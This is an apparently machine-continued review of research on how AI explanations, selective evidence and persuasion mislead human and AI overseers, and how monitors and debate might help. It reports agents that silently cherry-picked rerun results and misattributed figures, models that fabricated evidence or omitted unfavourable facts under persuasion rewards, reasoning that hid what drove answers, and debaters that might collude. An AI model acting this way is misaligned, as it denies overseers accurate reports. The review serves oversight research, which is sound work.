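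The researchers had the language model GPT-3 write the explanations by completing either "This is true because" or "This is false because". For each headline, they generated five honest and five deceptive explanations, ranked them automatically, and kept the best ones after checking them by hand. The participants therefore read selected explanations, much as they would from a provider who chose them deliberately.

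A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label therefore caused most of the shift, and the explanation increased the label's effect by a little over 40%.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may arise because they measured the size of each change regardless of its direction. Someone who gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The result doesn't show that people prefer deceptive explanations when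 they see both.

### Faulty logic and false premises

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity. An explanation is valid if the label must be correct whenever the explanation is true, and invalid otherwise. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were less persuasive than valid ones, with an estimated effect of −0.35. For true headlines, the estimate was similar (−0.31) but not statistically significant.

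Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot bad arguments could protect them. This would probably help with careless explanations, but a provider who wants to mislead readers can use a valid argument with a premise they can't test. Readers can check an argument's logic from the text alone, but they usually need outside information to check its premises.

Real technical details can make such a premise look sound. In an example from the same paper, an AI assistant defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by saying that two processes, lyophilization and chromatography, release greenhouse gases. Vaccine manufacturers do use both processes, so someone who looked them up would find that they exist, but there is no evidence that they cause significant emissions.

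Participants who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong labels, but the explanations did not increase this difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, but did not test how much these people knew.

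### Trust in wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the style of an explanation affects its readers. The 205 participants came from an American university and an online job platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a short explanation from an AI system. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating.

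A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote the explanations according to instructions that varied in four ways:

- The reasoning could be a plain statement or one of six other kinds, such as an analogy, a step-by-step derivation or an admission of uncertainty.
- The evidence could be citations and statistics, a formal proof, or a general appeal to what the model had learned.
- The tone could be neutral, sympathetic or flattering.
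- The format could be plain text, or text with visual emphasis such as tables and highlighting.

Smaller models checked that each explanation followed its instructions and rated how convincing it was. The researchers removed the least convincing ones.

In one sample question, about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, the system answers that the epiglottis moves upward, when it folds down over the airway. The explanation has a sympathetic tone, compares the epiglottis to a "smart lid" over the airway, and cites a well-known physiology textbook. The textbook is real and the comparison is good. A reader who thought about how a lid closes could even have used it to find the mistake.

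To measure the effect, Fan and colleagues define a trust miscalibration gap. For a question $q$ and a style of explanation $s$, it is

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big]$$

Here $T$ is the rating person $u$ gives, $e_A$ is the misleading explanation, $e_B$ is the honest one, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over people. In the experiment, the gap was the average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in correct ones. People who could always tell the two apart would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

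In about 65% of cases, participants said that their rating depended on the explanation rather than on their own knowledge or their general view of AI. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

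Across all ratings, average trust was about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for correct ones, a gap of about −0.4. The trust-retention ratio, which is trust in wrong answers divided by trust in correct ones, was about 92% overall and 99% where people relied on the explanation. These percentages make the problem look worse than it is because the scale starts at 1. If every participant had completely distrusted every wrong answer, the overall ratio would still have been about 21%.

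### What the trust ratings leave open

The comparison between correct and wrong answers shows how poorly readers told them apart, but not how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw the wrong answers without explanations. In the headline study, which did have a group that saw only labels, the explanations accounted for less than a third of the total effect.

Participants also made no decisions. Fan and colleagues say the rating measures willingness to rely on the answer, but the sample question asks how much the participant trusts the explanation. Someone might give the swallowing explanation a 5 because it is clear and refers to a textbook, and still choose a different answer in an exam.

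The researchers consider their results a lower bound for real systems, which may add time pressure and more persuasive interfaces. This is possible, but the experiment also made checking unusually difficult. Participants saw a warning whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine who left more than five times. The session took about 45 minutes, or little more than a minute per question. People with more time and a physiology textbook would probably do better.

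### Which questions misled people

The results differed widely by subject and difficulty. The table shows average trust on the scale from 1 to 7.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | | | |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
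| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| **Difficulty** | | | |
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

On easy questions, people clearly noticed that something was wrong. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, and in medicine and business the difference was larger.

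Fan and colleagues explain the differences between academic subjects by arguing that authoritative evidence is more persuasive in fields based on facts, while people scrutinize answers more in fields based on logic or interpretation. History fits this explanation badly, since it is full of facts and participants trusted its wrong answers least. A simpler explanation may be that participants could check some answers from memory. Most people remember some history from school, but few know how the larynx works. The subjects may also have differed in difficulty, and the analysis treats subject and difficulty separately.

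The paper's summary overstates the evidence that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication, with citations and a neutral tone. Citations raised trust in nearly every subject, and they appear in four of the ten combinations with the largest gaps and none of the ten with the smallest. But a neutral tone appears in six of the top ten and six of the bottom ten. All of the bottom ten used formal proofs, which the researchers allowed only in mathematics and logic, where participants were good at spotting wrong answers anyway. That subject had only 826 ratings of wrong answers for 42 possible combinations with a proof, so each combination had fewer than 20 ratings on average.

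### Which people were misled

Fan and colleagues identify three groups as most vulnerable: younger people, people with less formal education, and people who already trusted AI. The first two groups had smaller gaps between wrong and correct answers. The gap was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24, compared with about −0.5 or wider for every older group. It was −0.26 for people whose education ended with high school, compared with −0.59 for people with a master's degree.

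People with a high school diploma and people with a master's degree trusted wrong answers about equally, with average ratings of 4.37 and 4.38. The gap in trust between correct and wrong answers was larger for people with a master's degree because they trusted correct answers more, at 4.97 compared with 4.63. More educated people were better at telling the answers apart, though they were no more suspicious of wrong ones. That skill is valuable, but it would not much help an overseer whose main job is to stop bad outputs.

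The finding about prior trust depends even more on the choice of measure. People who strongly trusted AI at the start had the largest gap of any prior-trust group, −1.17, so by the paper's measure they were the least misled. Yet they rated wrong answers 4.61, slightly above average. This group had only about five people, so neither number is strong evidence.

Trust also changed little during the session. Ratings fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 over all 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. The study reports that trust fell to about 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row, but it counts an attack as detected whenever a participant gives a rating of 3 or less. Someone who distrusted every answer from the start would produce the same pattern, so this does not show that people learn from catching mistakes.

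### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

Researchers call it overreliance when a person follows wrong advice from an AI system. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations increase overreliance when the reader can easily see the evidence. The 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model had labelled each claim true or false, and half the labels were wrong. Participants could either use the label or say that the claim needed more research.

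A third of the participants saw only the label and a percentage for the model's certainty. Another third also read an explanation of the label, and the rest read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. All participants could open the two documents the model had used by clicking a box in the same window. They had up to five minutes for each claim.

| | Label only | Label explained | Certainty explained |
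|---|---|---|---|
| Used the label when it was correct | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the label when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the labels were not statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, so explaining the label could still have increased its use by a few percentage points.

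One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled this false and explained that the claim misrepresented a professor, who had written that a well-placed windmill could produce that much energy in three years or less. A participant could open the first document to check this. Participants in the other experiments had no such document, so they could only compare an explanation with what they already knew and check whether it contradicted itself.

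Many participants made these comparisons. Some wrote that they found errors in the model's logic by reading its explanations, and others lost trust in it when its label contradicted the documents. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked a link to evidence on another website. Keeping the documents in the same window probably helped, though people may also take fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions.

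### Why the evidence may not deserve all the credit

The experiment cannot show whether visible evidence cancels the harm that Danry and colleagues found, because everyone in it had access to the documents and there was no group without evidence to compare them with. The two studies also differed in other ways. In this experiment, the model's errors were ordinary mistakes, and its explanations had to refer to specific passages. Nobody had instructed it to defend a wrong answer or kept only its most convincing attempts.

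Participants could also be cautious easily, because they could ask for more research without penalty and did not have to do it themselves. A loan officer or a content moderator with a queue of cases would spend her own time on each request. Even under these favourable conditions, people used more than a third of the wrong labels.

Trust ratings would have been an unreliable substitute for these decisions. People who trusted the system more used its labels more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation between participants. The paper also reports a negative correlation within each of its three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation overall.

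### Expertise, time and access to sources

Together, these experiments suggest that a reader's general ability matters less than whether she can check the particular claim. Legal experts trusted a model because its explanation did not mention race, but they could not find out whether the model used race. People with master's degrees trusted wrong answers about as much as people who had only finished high school. Participants did better when they could rely on what they knew about the question, or when they had the documents and several minutes to read them. However, none of the experiments compared experts with laypeople on the same task, or varied the reader's time separately from her access to sources.

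Expertise should help most when it lets the reader test the answer directly. A doctor would reject the claim about the epiglottis even if it cited a textbook. Her expertise wouldn't help her judge an explanation of how a diagnostic model reached its conclusion in the same way, because she wasn't trained in how the model works. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might respond differently from their participants, and Warren and colleagues also call for studies with experts.

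More time helps only if readers have evidence to check and actually check it. In the fact-checking study, 83% of participants without a written explanation opened every document, compared with slightly more than half of those who had one. For many people, the explanation replaced some of the reading. This saves time if the explanation summarises the documents correctly. If it doesn't, readers who skip documents are less likely to notice, which benefits a provider that wants to mislead them. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

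Source labels can cause a similar problem. Fan and colleagues propose software that looks up every citation and number in an explanation and marks each one as verified or not, though they did not test this. If the software only confirmed that the physiology textbook exists, the wrong answer about swallowing would appear with a "verified" label. To catch the error, the software would have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer.

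Even someone who reads the documents carefully depends on whoever chose them. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess the quality of a source, and took statistics as a good sign. The researchers warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, especially if the documents were longer or more complex than those in the study. If Bob's explanation accurately described the five files he had picked, an auditor who read all five in full would find that it matched them.

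## AI systems that choose what their overseers read

Suppose the auditor has an AI agent test Bob's model instead of reading his files herself. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running code and reading the results. This one submits 3,000 altered loan applications to Bob's model, repeats some tests with different settings and abandons others. It then gives the auditor a two-page summary that cites five tests, which makes the agent the provider. The auditor can rerun the five tests, but she doesn't know how many others there were or why the agent picked these.

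Bob had a fixed number of files, but an agent produces new evidence as it works. The longer the task, the more results it can choose from, while the auditor still has time to read only five. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) contrast agents with human analysts, whom readers can question. People often read an agent's report without seeing the code, logs or intermediate files behind it.

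### Research reports written by agents

Research tasks are useful for studying this problem because investigators can compare the final report with everything the agent did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none of it.

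Both agents reported better results than that. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best scores. If such runs differ only by normally distributed noise, the best of ten scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both agents also described their methods in detail while barely acknowledging the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

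The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is fairly strong evidence that the agents selected results knowingly, although it comes from two models and one task. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. An overseer who had only Sol's write-up could not have known about the reruns.

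Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. It searched the project's code for the method's name but did not mention the method in its report.

Many wrong numbers in agents' papers may have a more ordinary explanation. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Nine agents each attempted fifteen problems, and none of their papers met the scientists' standard. An AI judge also checked the papers' integrity by comparing them with the agents' files, and only 21 of the 135 passed.

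Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report 91% accuracy for its new method when its files show that figure for the old one. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these errors.

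One program's checks include whether the words around a number match the result it supposedly came from. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too. An overseer should therefore treat uncertified numbers as unchecked rather than false.

A misattributed number can result from careless bookkeeping or from picking the more flattering run, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. The judge tested for open cheating, such as typing results directly into the code, and almost never found any. The papers therefore show that agents make many reporting errors, but they are weak evidence that agents choose those errors to impress the reader.

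### How approval rewards convincing evidence

Training on a reader's approval can teach an agent to show flattering evidence without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent tries to fix ten faults in a program, succeeds eight times, and describes three of the attempts in its report. Readers approve 60% of reports that include a failure and 90% of reports that show three successes. Suppose also that the agent starts out writing both kinds equally often, and that each round of training changes their probabilities in proportion to their approval rates. After $n$ rounds, the odds are

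$$\frac{P(\text{three successes})}{P(\text{includes a failure})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^n$$

After ten rounds, the agent is 58 times as likely to write the flattering report. Real training methods are more complicated but also make the flattering report more likely. This process never compares the report with the seven attempts the agent left out, and the agent doesn't need to model what the reader believes.

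The effect would disappear if readers examined all ten attempts and approved only representative reports, but people ask for a report because they don't have time to do that. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had little time, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model received such training.

A single flattering report does little to show that an agent is being strategic. A better test keeps the evidence fixed and changes what the reader can check or what the agent gains from the verdict. If the agent then discloses different things, its choice depends on the reader or the reward, whether or not it has anything like a plan.

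### Changing what the reader can check

Mahmud and colleagues ran such a test with their persuasion game. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, only half of which can be checked. The receiver can make at most eight checks and then estimates every fact. The sender scores points when the receiver overestimates certain facts. It loses points for each fact it states and when a check exposes a lie.

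The researchers held a tournament among five models, then replayed the game under different rules with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could not check anything, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing and began leaving out unfavourable facts instead.

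Here the same model changed what it disclosed when the checks changed, which is good evidence of strategic choice. An overseer who verifies every statement in a report may therefore get fewer false statements but more omissions. However, the researchers had told the sender to persuade, and it saved a fee whenever it left something out. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would behave this way when summarising ordinary work.

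Senders also left out a larger share of the facts when they had more to report. Weighted by importance, the share omitted rose from 9% in the small games to 54% in the large ones for Kimi K2 Thinking, and from 8% to 50% for Grok. Fees probably explain part of the increase, but agents on long tasks have a similar reason to be brief.

To help one receiver, Mahmud and colleagues gave it statistics on which claims the most successful receivers had checked, along with a limit on its own checks. The gap between this receiver and the best one in the tournament shrank by 5% in the small games and 24% in the large ones. Most of the improvement came from spending less on checks, so the advice did little to reveal what senders had omitted.

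### Training models to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested how far language models could shift the opinion of a small receiver model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards supporting a claim, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 with three. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62. They also trained a model with only 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for changing the receiver's opinion. Its effect over three messages rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it became more persuasive to two other models that it had not encountered in training.

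They interpret some of this as strategic disclosure because the larger models' messages became less similar to each other as the conversation went on. This evidence is indirect, since the senders had no fixed set of facts, so nobody could list what they had left out, and a sender might vary its messages to avoid repeating itself. The experiment shows that rewards can make models more persuasive, but not that the models learned to select evidence.

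Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, gave their senders a fixed list of evidence. They used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, acted as prosecutors, and a larger model acted as a juror, who reported a probability of conviction after each of three messages. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the prosecutor's reward was

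$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability and $\mu_3$ the final one. The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor told the truth.

With a sceptical juror, who started at a probability of 0.1, training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, a house sale and nutrition advice.

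Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the model could earn the reward without dishonesty. But honest and dishonest methods earned the same reward if they changed the juror's belief by the same amount, so training could strengthen whichever the model found first.

Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether the invented facts were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same inventions, and did worse in the middle of a trial than when the researchers asked them separately. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than deliberate deception, even though training had rewarded it. The researchers counted invented and distorted evidence, so their results don't measure how often the prosecutors misled the juror by choosing among true items.

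### What reduced the fabrication

Before training the prosecutors to persuade, Wei and colleagues tried giving them definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies, or honest examples to learn from. Both reduced dishonest behaviour at first, but the effect faded as training continued. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning but still used them in its message to the juror.

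Teaching the prosecutors to detect fabrications did not help either, since it gave them no reason to avoid making their own. They became almost perfect at detection but still used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

Penalties worked better. Deducting 0.3 points of reward for each forbidden strategy reduced the average number of these strategies per trial by about 55%. When the prosecutors had also learned from honest examples written by a stronger model, the number fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. The penalties reduced pressure more than false or distorted evidence, and they made the prosecutors less persuasive. With penalties alone, training increased the juror's change in belief by 26% to 27%, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one without penalties.

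These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because the model that played the juror also identified the forbidden strategies, both to set the penalties and to measure the results. The prosecutors may have learned partly to avoid what this model detected.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what drove the answer

An overseer who distrusts an agent's report could read its chain of thought instead. Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models tested how much this would reveal by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that used the hint mentioned it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites it as one of several studies that found models often used hints without mentioning them.

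The same paper cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A hint can give away the answer and remove that need, so tests with hints may make reasoning look less faithful than it is on hard tasks. These tests also evaluate a whole response, but an overseer may want to know which step in a long argument affected the answer.

Agents get much of their information from tools, for example by searching a mailbox or opening a document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models are as open about influences that arrive this way as about those in the user's message. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's views in either the user's message or a tool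 result. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

Let $C$ be the share of answers that matched the preference, and $V$ the share of those in which the reasoning stated a decision to adapt the answer to it. The share of answers that followed the preference silently is then

$$U = C(1-V)$$

If half the answers match the preference and the reasoning acknowledges this in 40% of them, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. In the experiment, $C$ was between 43% and 58% in every condition. All 15 models acknowledged the preference less often when it came from a tool than from the user, and less often when it came as raw material than as a summary. Silent matches were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool.

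Some of these matches may have been coincidences. The researchers presented each question with preferences on both sides, so a model that ignored the user and picked a side would still match the preference about half the time, and would have no influence to acknowledge. They reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model had not taken a firm position without the information. Some coincidences could remain, however, and they could account for part of the difference if models paid less attention to tool results.

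Instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent matches became more common with user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning helped the two GPT-OSS models but didn't help DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same way.

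The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna try to identify the answers that followed a preference. Its score was the probability that it rated such an answer more suspicious than one that did not follow a preference, so 0.5 is chance. Given both the answer and the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the preference came from the user, and nothing detectable when it came from a tool. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, slightly more.

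These results show that the models left the user's preference out of their reasoning, but not that they concealed it strategically. Nobody rewarded the models for hiding it, and the warning about a monitor had little effect. An overseer who reads the reasoning to find out what influenced an agent will still miss this information, whether or not the agent meant to hide it.

### Models as readers

Since people can't read everything that agents produce, developers also use other models as overseers. These models have become very good at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors models could detect in studies of public policy. The best reasoning models found about 30% in early 2025, and in July 2026 one model found 99% in a set of cases with one error each. The 99% figure doesn't account for false alarms, which the paper measured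 with an earlier model.

Finding an error in a report is easier than noticing that a relevant result is missing, because the report contains the error. In the game by Mahmud and colleagues, receivers had to guess the facts that senders left out. A cautious receiver would have guessed well below average, but the receivers guessed at most slightly below average in the small games, and three of the five models guessed almost exactly the average in the large games. Like the students in the urn experiment, they were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

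Models that were good at persuading were also not always good at judging. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders but the second-worst receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was a strong receiver but a weak sender. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that writes convincing reports is good at judging them.

Verdicts also vary with the choice of judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model check the integrity of 30 of the agents' papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge did. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models. Six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception had largely disappeared in newer models, so the experiments on older models may be out of date. But AI judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own reports.

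### What a monitor must check

Even a model that verifies every item can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent reports that it rewrote a program's login page and that all 200 automated tests passed. Both statements could be true even if the tests ran before the rewrite or none of them covered the login page. A reader who concludes that the new page works has assumed that neither was the case, though the agent never said so.

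Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that true items can lead language models to accept unsupported claims, often with high confidence. A monitor must therefore check whether the items together support a claim, as well as whether each is true. It must also check whether readers who agree have independent evidence. Hu and colleagues let five copies of a model vote, and in a separate test had another model review the copies' reports and the original items. Neither was a reliable safeguard, because all the models used the same evidence.

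Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether each item, if true, would establish the conclusion or only make it plausible. It sets aside the items of the second kind and checks whether any direct support remains. When four models were given the monitor's assessment before they decided, their accuracy improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the items contained real or fictional names.

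The monitor checks for a single item that establishes the conclusion, so it can fail to recognise a sound argument that combines several. In one comparison, it found direct support for 6% of the rumours and only 39% of the claims that were not rumours. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone selected the evidence to mislead.

Evidence that directly supports an agent's conclusion may still be selected unfairly. To show that a login page works, the agent could cite one test in which it worked and leave out 40 in which it failed. A monitor that sees only the cited test would find that it supports the conclusion. To find the failures, the overseer needs the full log, or a second system with a reason to look for evidence against the agent's conclusion.

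## Debate between AI systems that select evidence for opposite sides

The agent that tested Bob's model chose which five tests the auditor would read about. The auditor could give a second agent the full log and reward it for showing that the first one was wrong. The second agent would have a reason to look for the tests the first one left out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them debate. Two systems read a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the single winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues hoped that a system trained by debating copies of itself would learn that honesty wins, so that people could later use its answers without holding a debate each time.

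The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues gave some early evidence for this, but wrote that only experiments could show whether it is true in a particular setting.

### What an opponent can add

Bob showed the auditor five files of men his model had refused and left out the 45 it had accepted. An opponent with access to all 50 files could reply with the file of one accepted man who had the same income and years of work as Alice. After reading six files, the auditor would know that Bob's five were a poor guide to the model's decisions.

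An opponent can also help the auditor check a statement about all 50 files. Suppose Bob claims that the model refused 30 of the men, when it refused five. The opponent asks him how many were in the first 25 files and how many in the last 25. If Bob's two counts add up to 30, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks him to split it again. After six rounds a single file remains, and the auditor opens it to see who was right. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

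They compare debate to a result in complexity theory. Let $H$ be a check that the judge can carry out quickly on a question $q$. A single adviser can convince this judge only by finding some proof $x$ that passes the check. If an opponent can answer, $x$ also has to survive every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

The first formula describes the problem class NP. With more rounds of replies, perfect players could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a length-limited game of Go. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since real systems are not perfect players and people are not simple checking programs.

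Adding a second sender doesn't automatically solve the problem of selective evidence. In the urn game, a second sender might want the receiver to guess yellow. If each sender has 50 balls to choose from and may show one, the first can nearly always show an A and the second can nearly always show a D, whatever the colour of the urn, so the receiver learns almost nothing. An opponent helps when the truth leaves it with evidence that the other side can't match, such as the accepted man's file or a count that the judge can check.

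### Evidence that neither side can fake

Debate also requires that the players cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin the judge never sees. One player says heads, the other says tails, and no argument can show the judge who is right. If Bob could alter his files, or if his opponent could see only the files he released, the auditor would be in much the same position.

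Debaters don't have to reveal every piece of evidence, as long as they could reveal any one piece. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. Each player can say anything but may reveal only one pixel. If one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a player who doesn't challenge a statement has in effect accepted it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play.

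The players must also really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If the auditor's second agent were a copy of the first, and both preferred a favourable verdict on Bob's model, they could both keep quiet about the missing tests.

### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues ran their first formal experiment on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The judges were two small neural networks that never saw a whole image. The researchers trained one to recognise digits from six pixels chosen at random from the inked part of the image, and the other from four. With random pixels, the six-pixel judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

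Two players then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. In the six-pixel game, each revealed three. They could choose which inked pixels to reveal but could not make any up. Both chose their moves with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge on each, which made them close to ideal players.

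In one version of the game, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. The judge compared its scores for that digit and the true one, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit. The judge chose among all ten, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, liar committed |
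|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference. Without it, a liar who started by making a 3 look like an 8 could switch to a 5 if the honest player's pixels ruled out the 8. Bob would have the same freedom if he could explain Alice's refusal by her income and then switch to her years of work after the opponent answered.

Moving second was also an advantage. In the six-pixel game without commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. The table gives the average of these two rates.

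### Comparing the judge with the debate

Irving and colleagues describe the committed game as turning a judge with 59.4% accuracy into a debate with 88.9% accuracy, but the two figures measure different tasks. On random pixels, the judge picks one of ten digits, so the true digit has to score higher than nine others. In a committed game, it has to score higher than only one. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time in the first task and 50% in the second.

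Subtracting the effect of guessing would not fix the comparison, because another rule favoured the liar. The researchers played each image against all nine false digits and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. To win the committed game, the honest player therefore had to beat all nine, which is harder than winning a single choice between two digits.

The game without commitment is a closer match to the random-pixel baseline, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. Debate still had a clear benefit there, raising accuracy over random pixels by 15 percentage points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four, even though a liar picked half the pixels.

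The committed liar's remaining wins in the six-pixel game were concentrated in games where it passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, because players could reveal only inked pixels. An 8 has ink in places where a 5 is blank, so the honest player could have won by showing a blank pixel there. Bob's opponent would have the same trouble if the rules allowed only the files of refused applicants, because the evidence against Bob is in the files of accepted ones.

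The judge stayed fixed during the games, whereas later work trains a classifier against opposed selectors. Training the judge along with the players would have required knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows them.

### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who has to decide whether to accept one model's answer is in the same kind of interaction.

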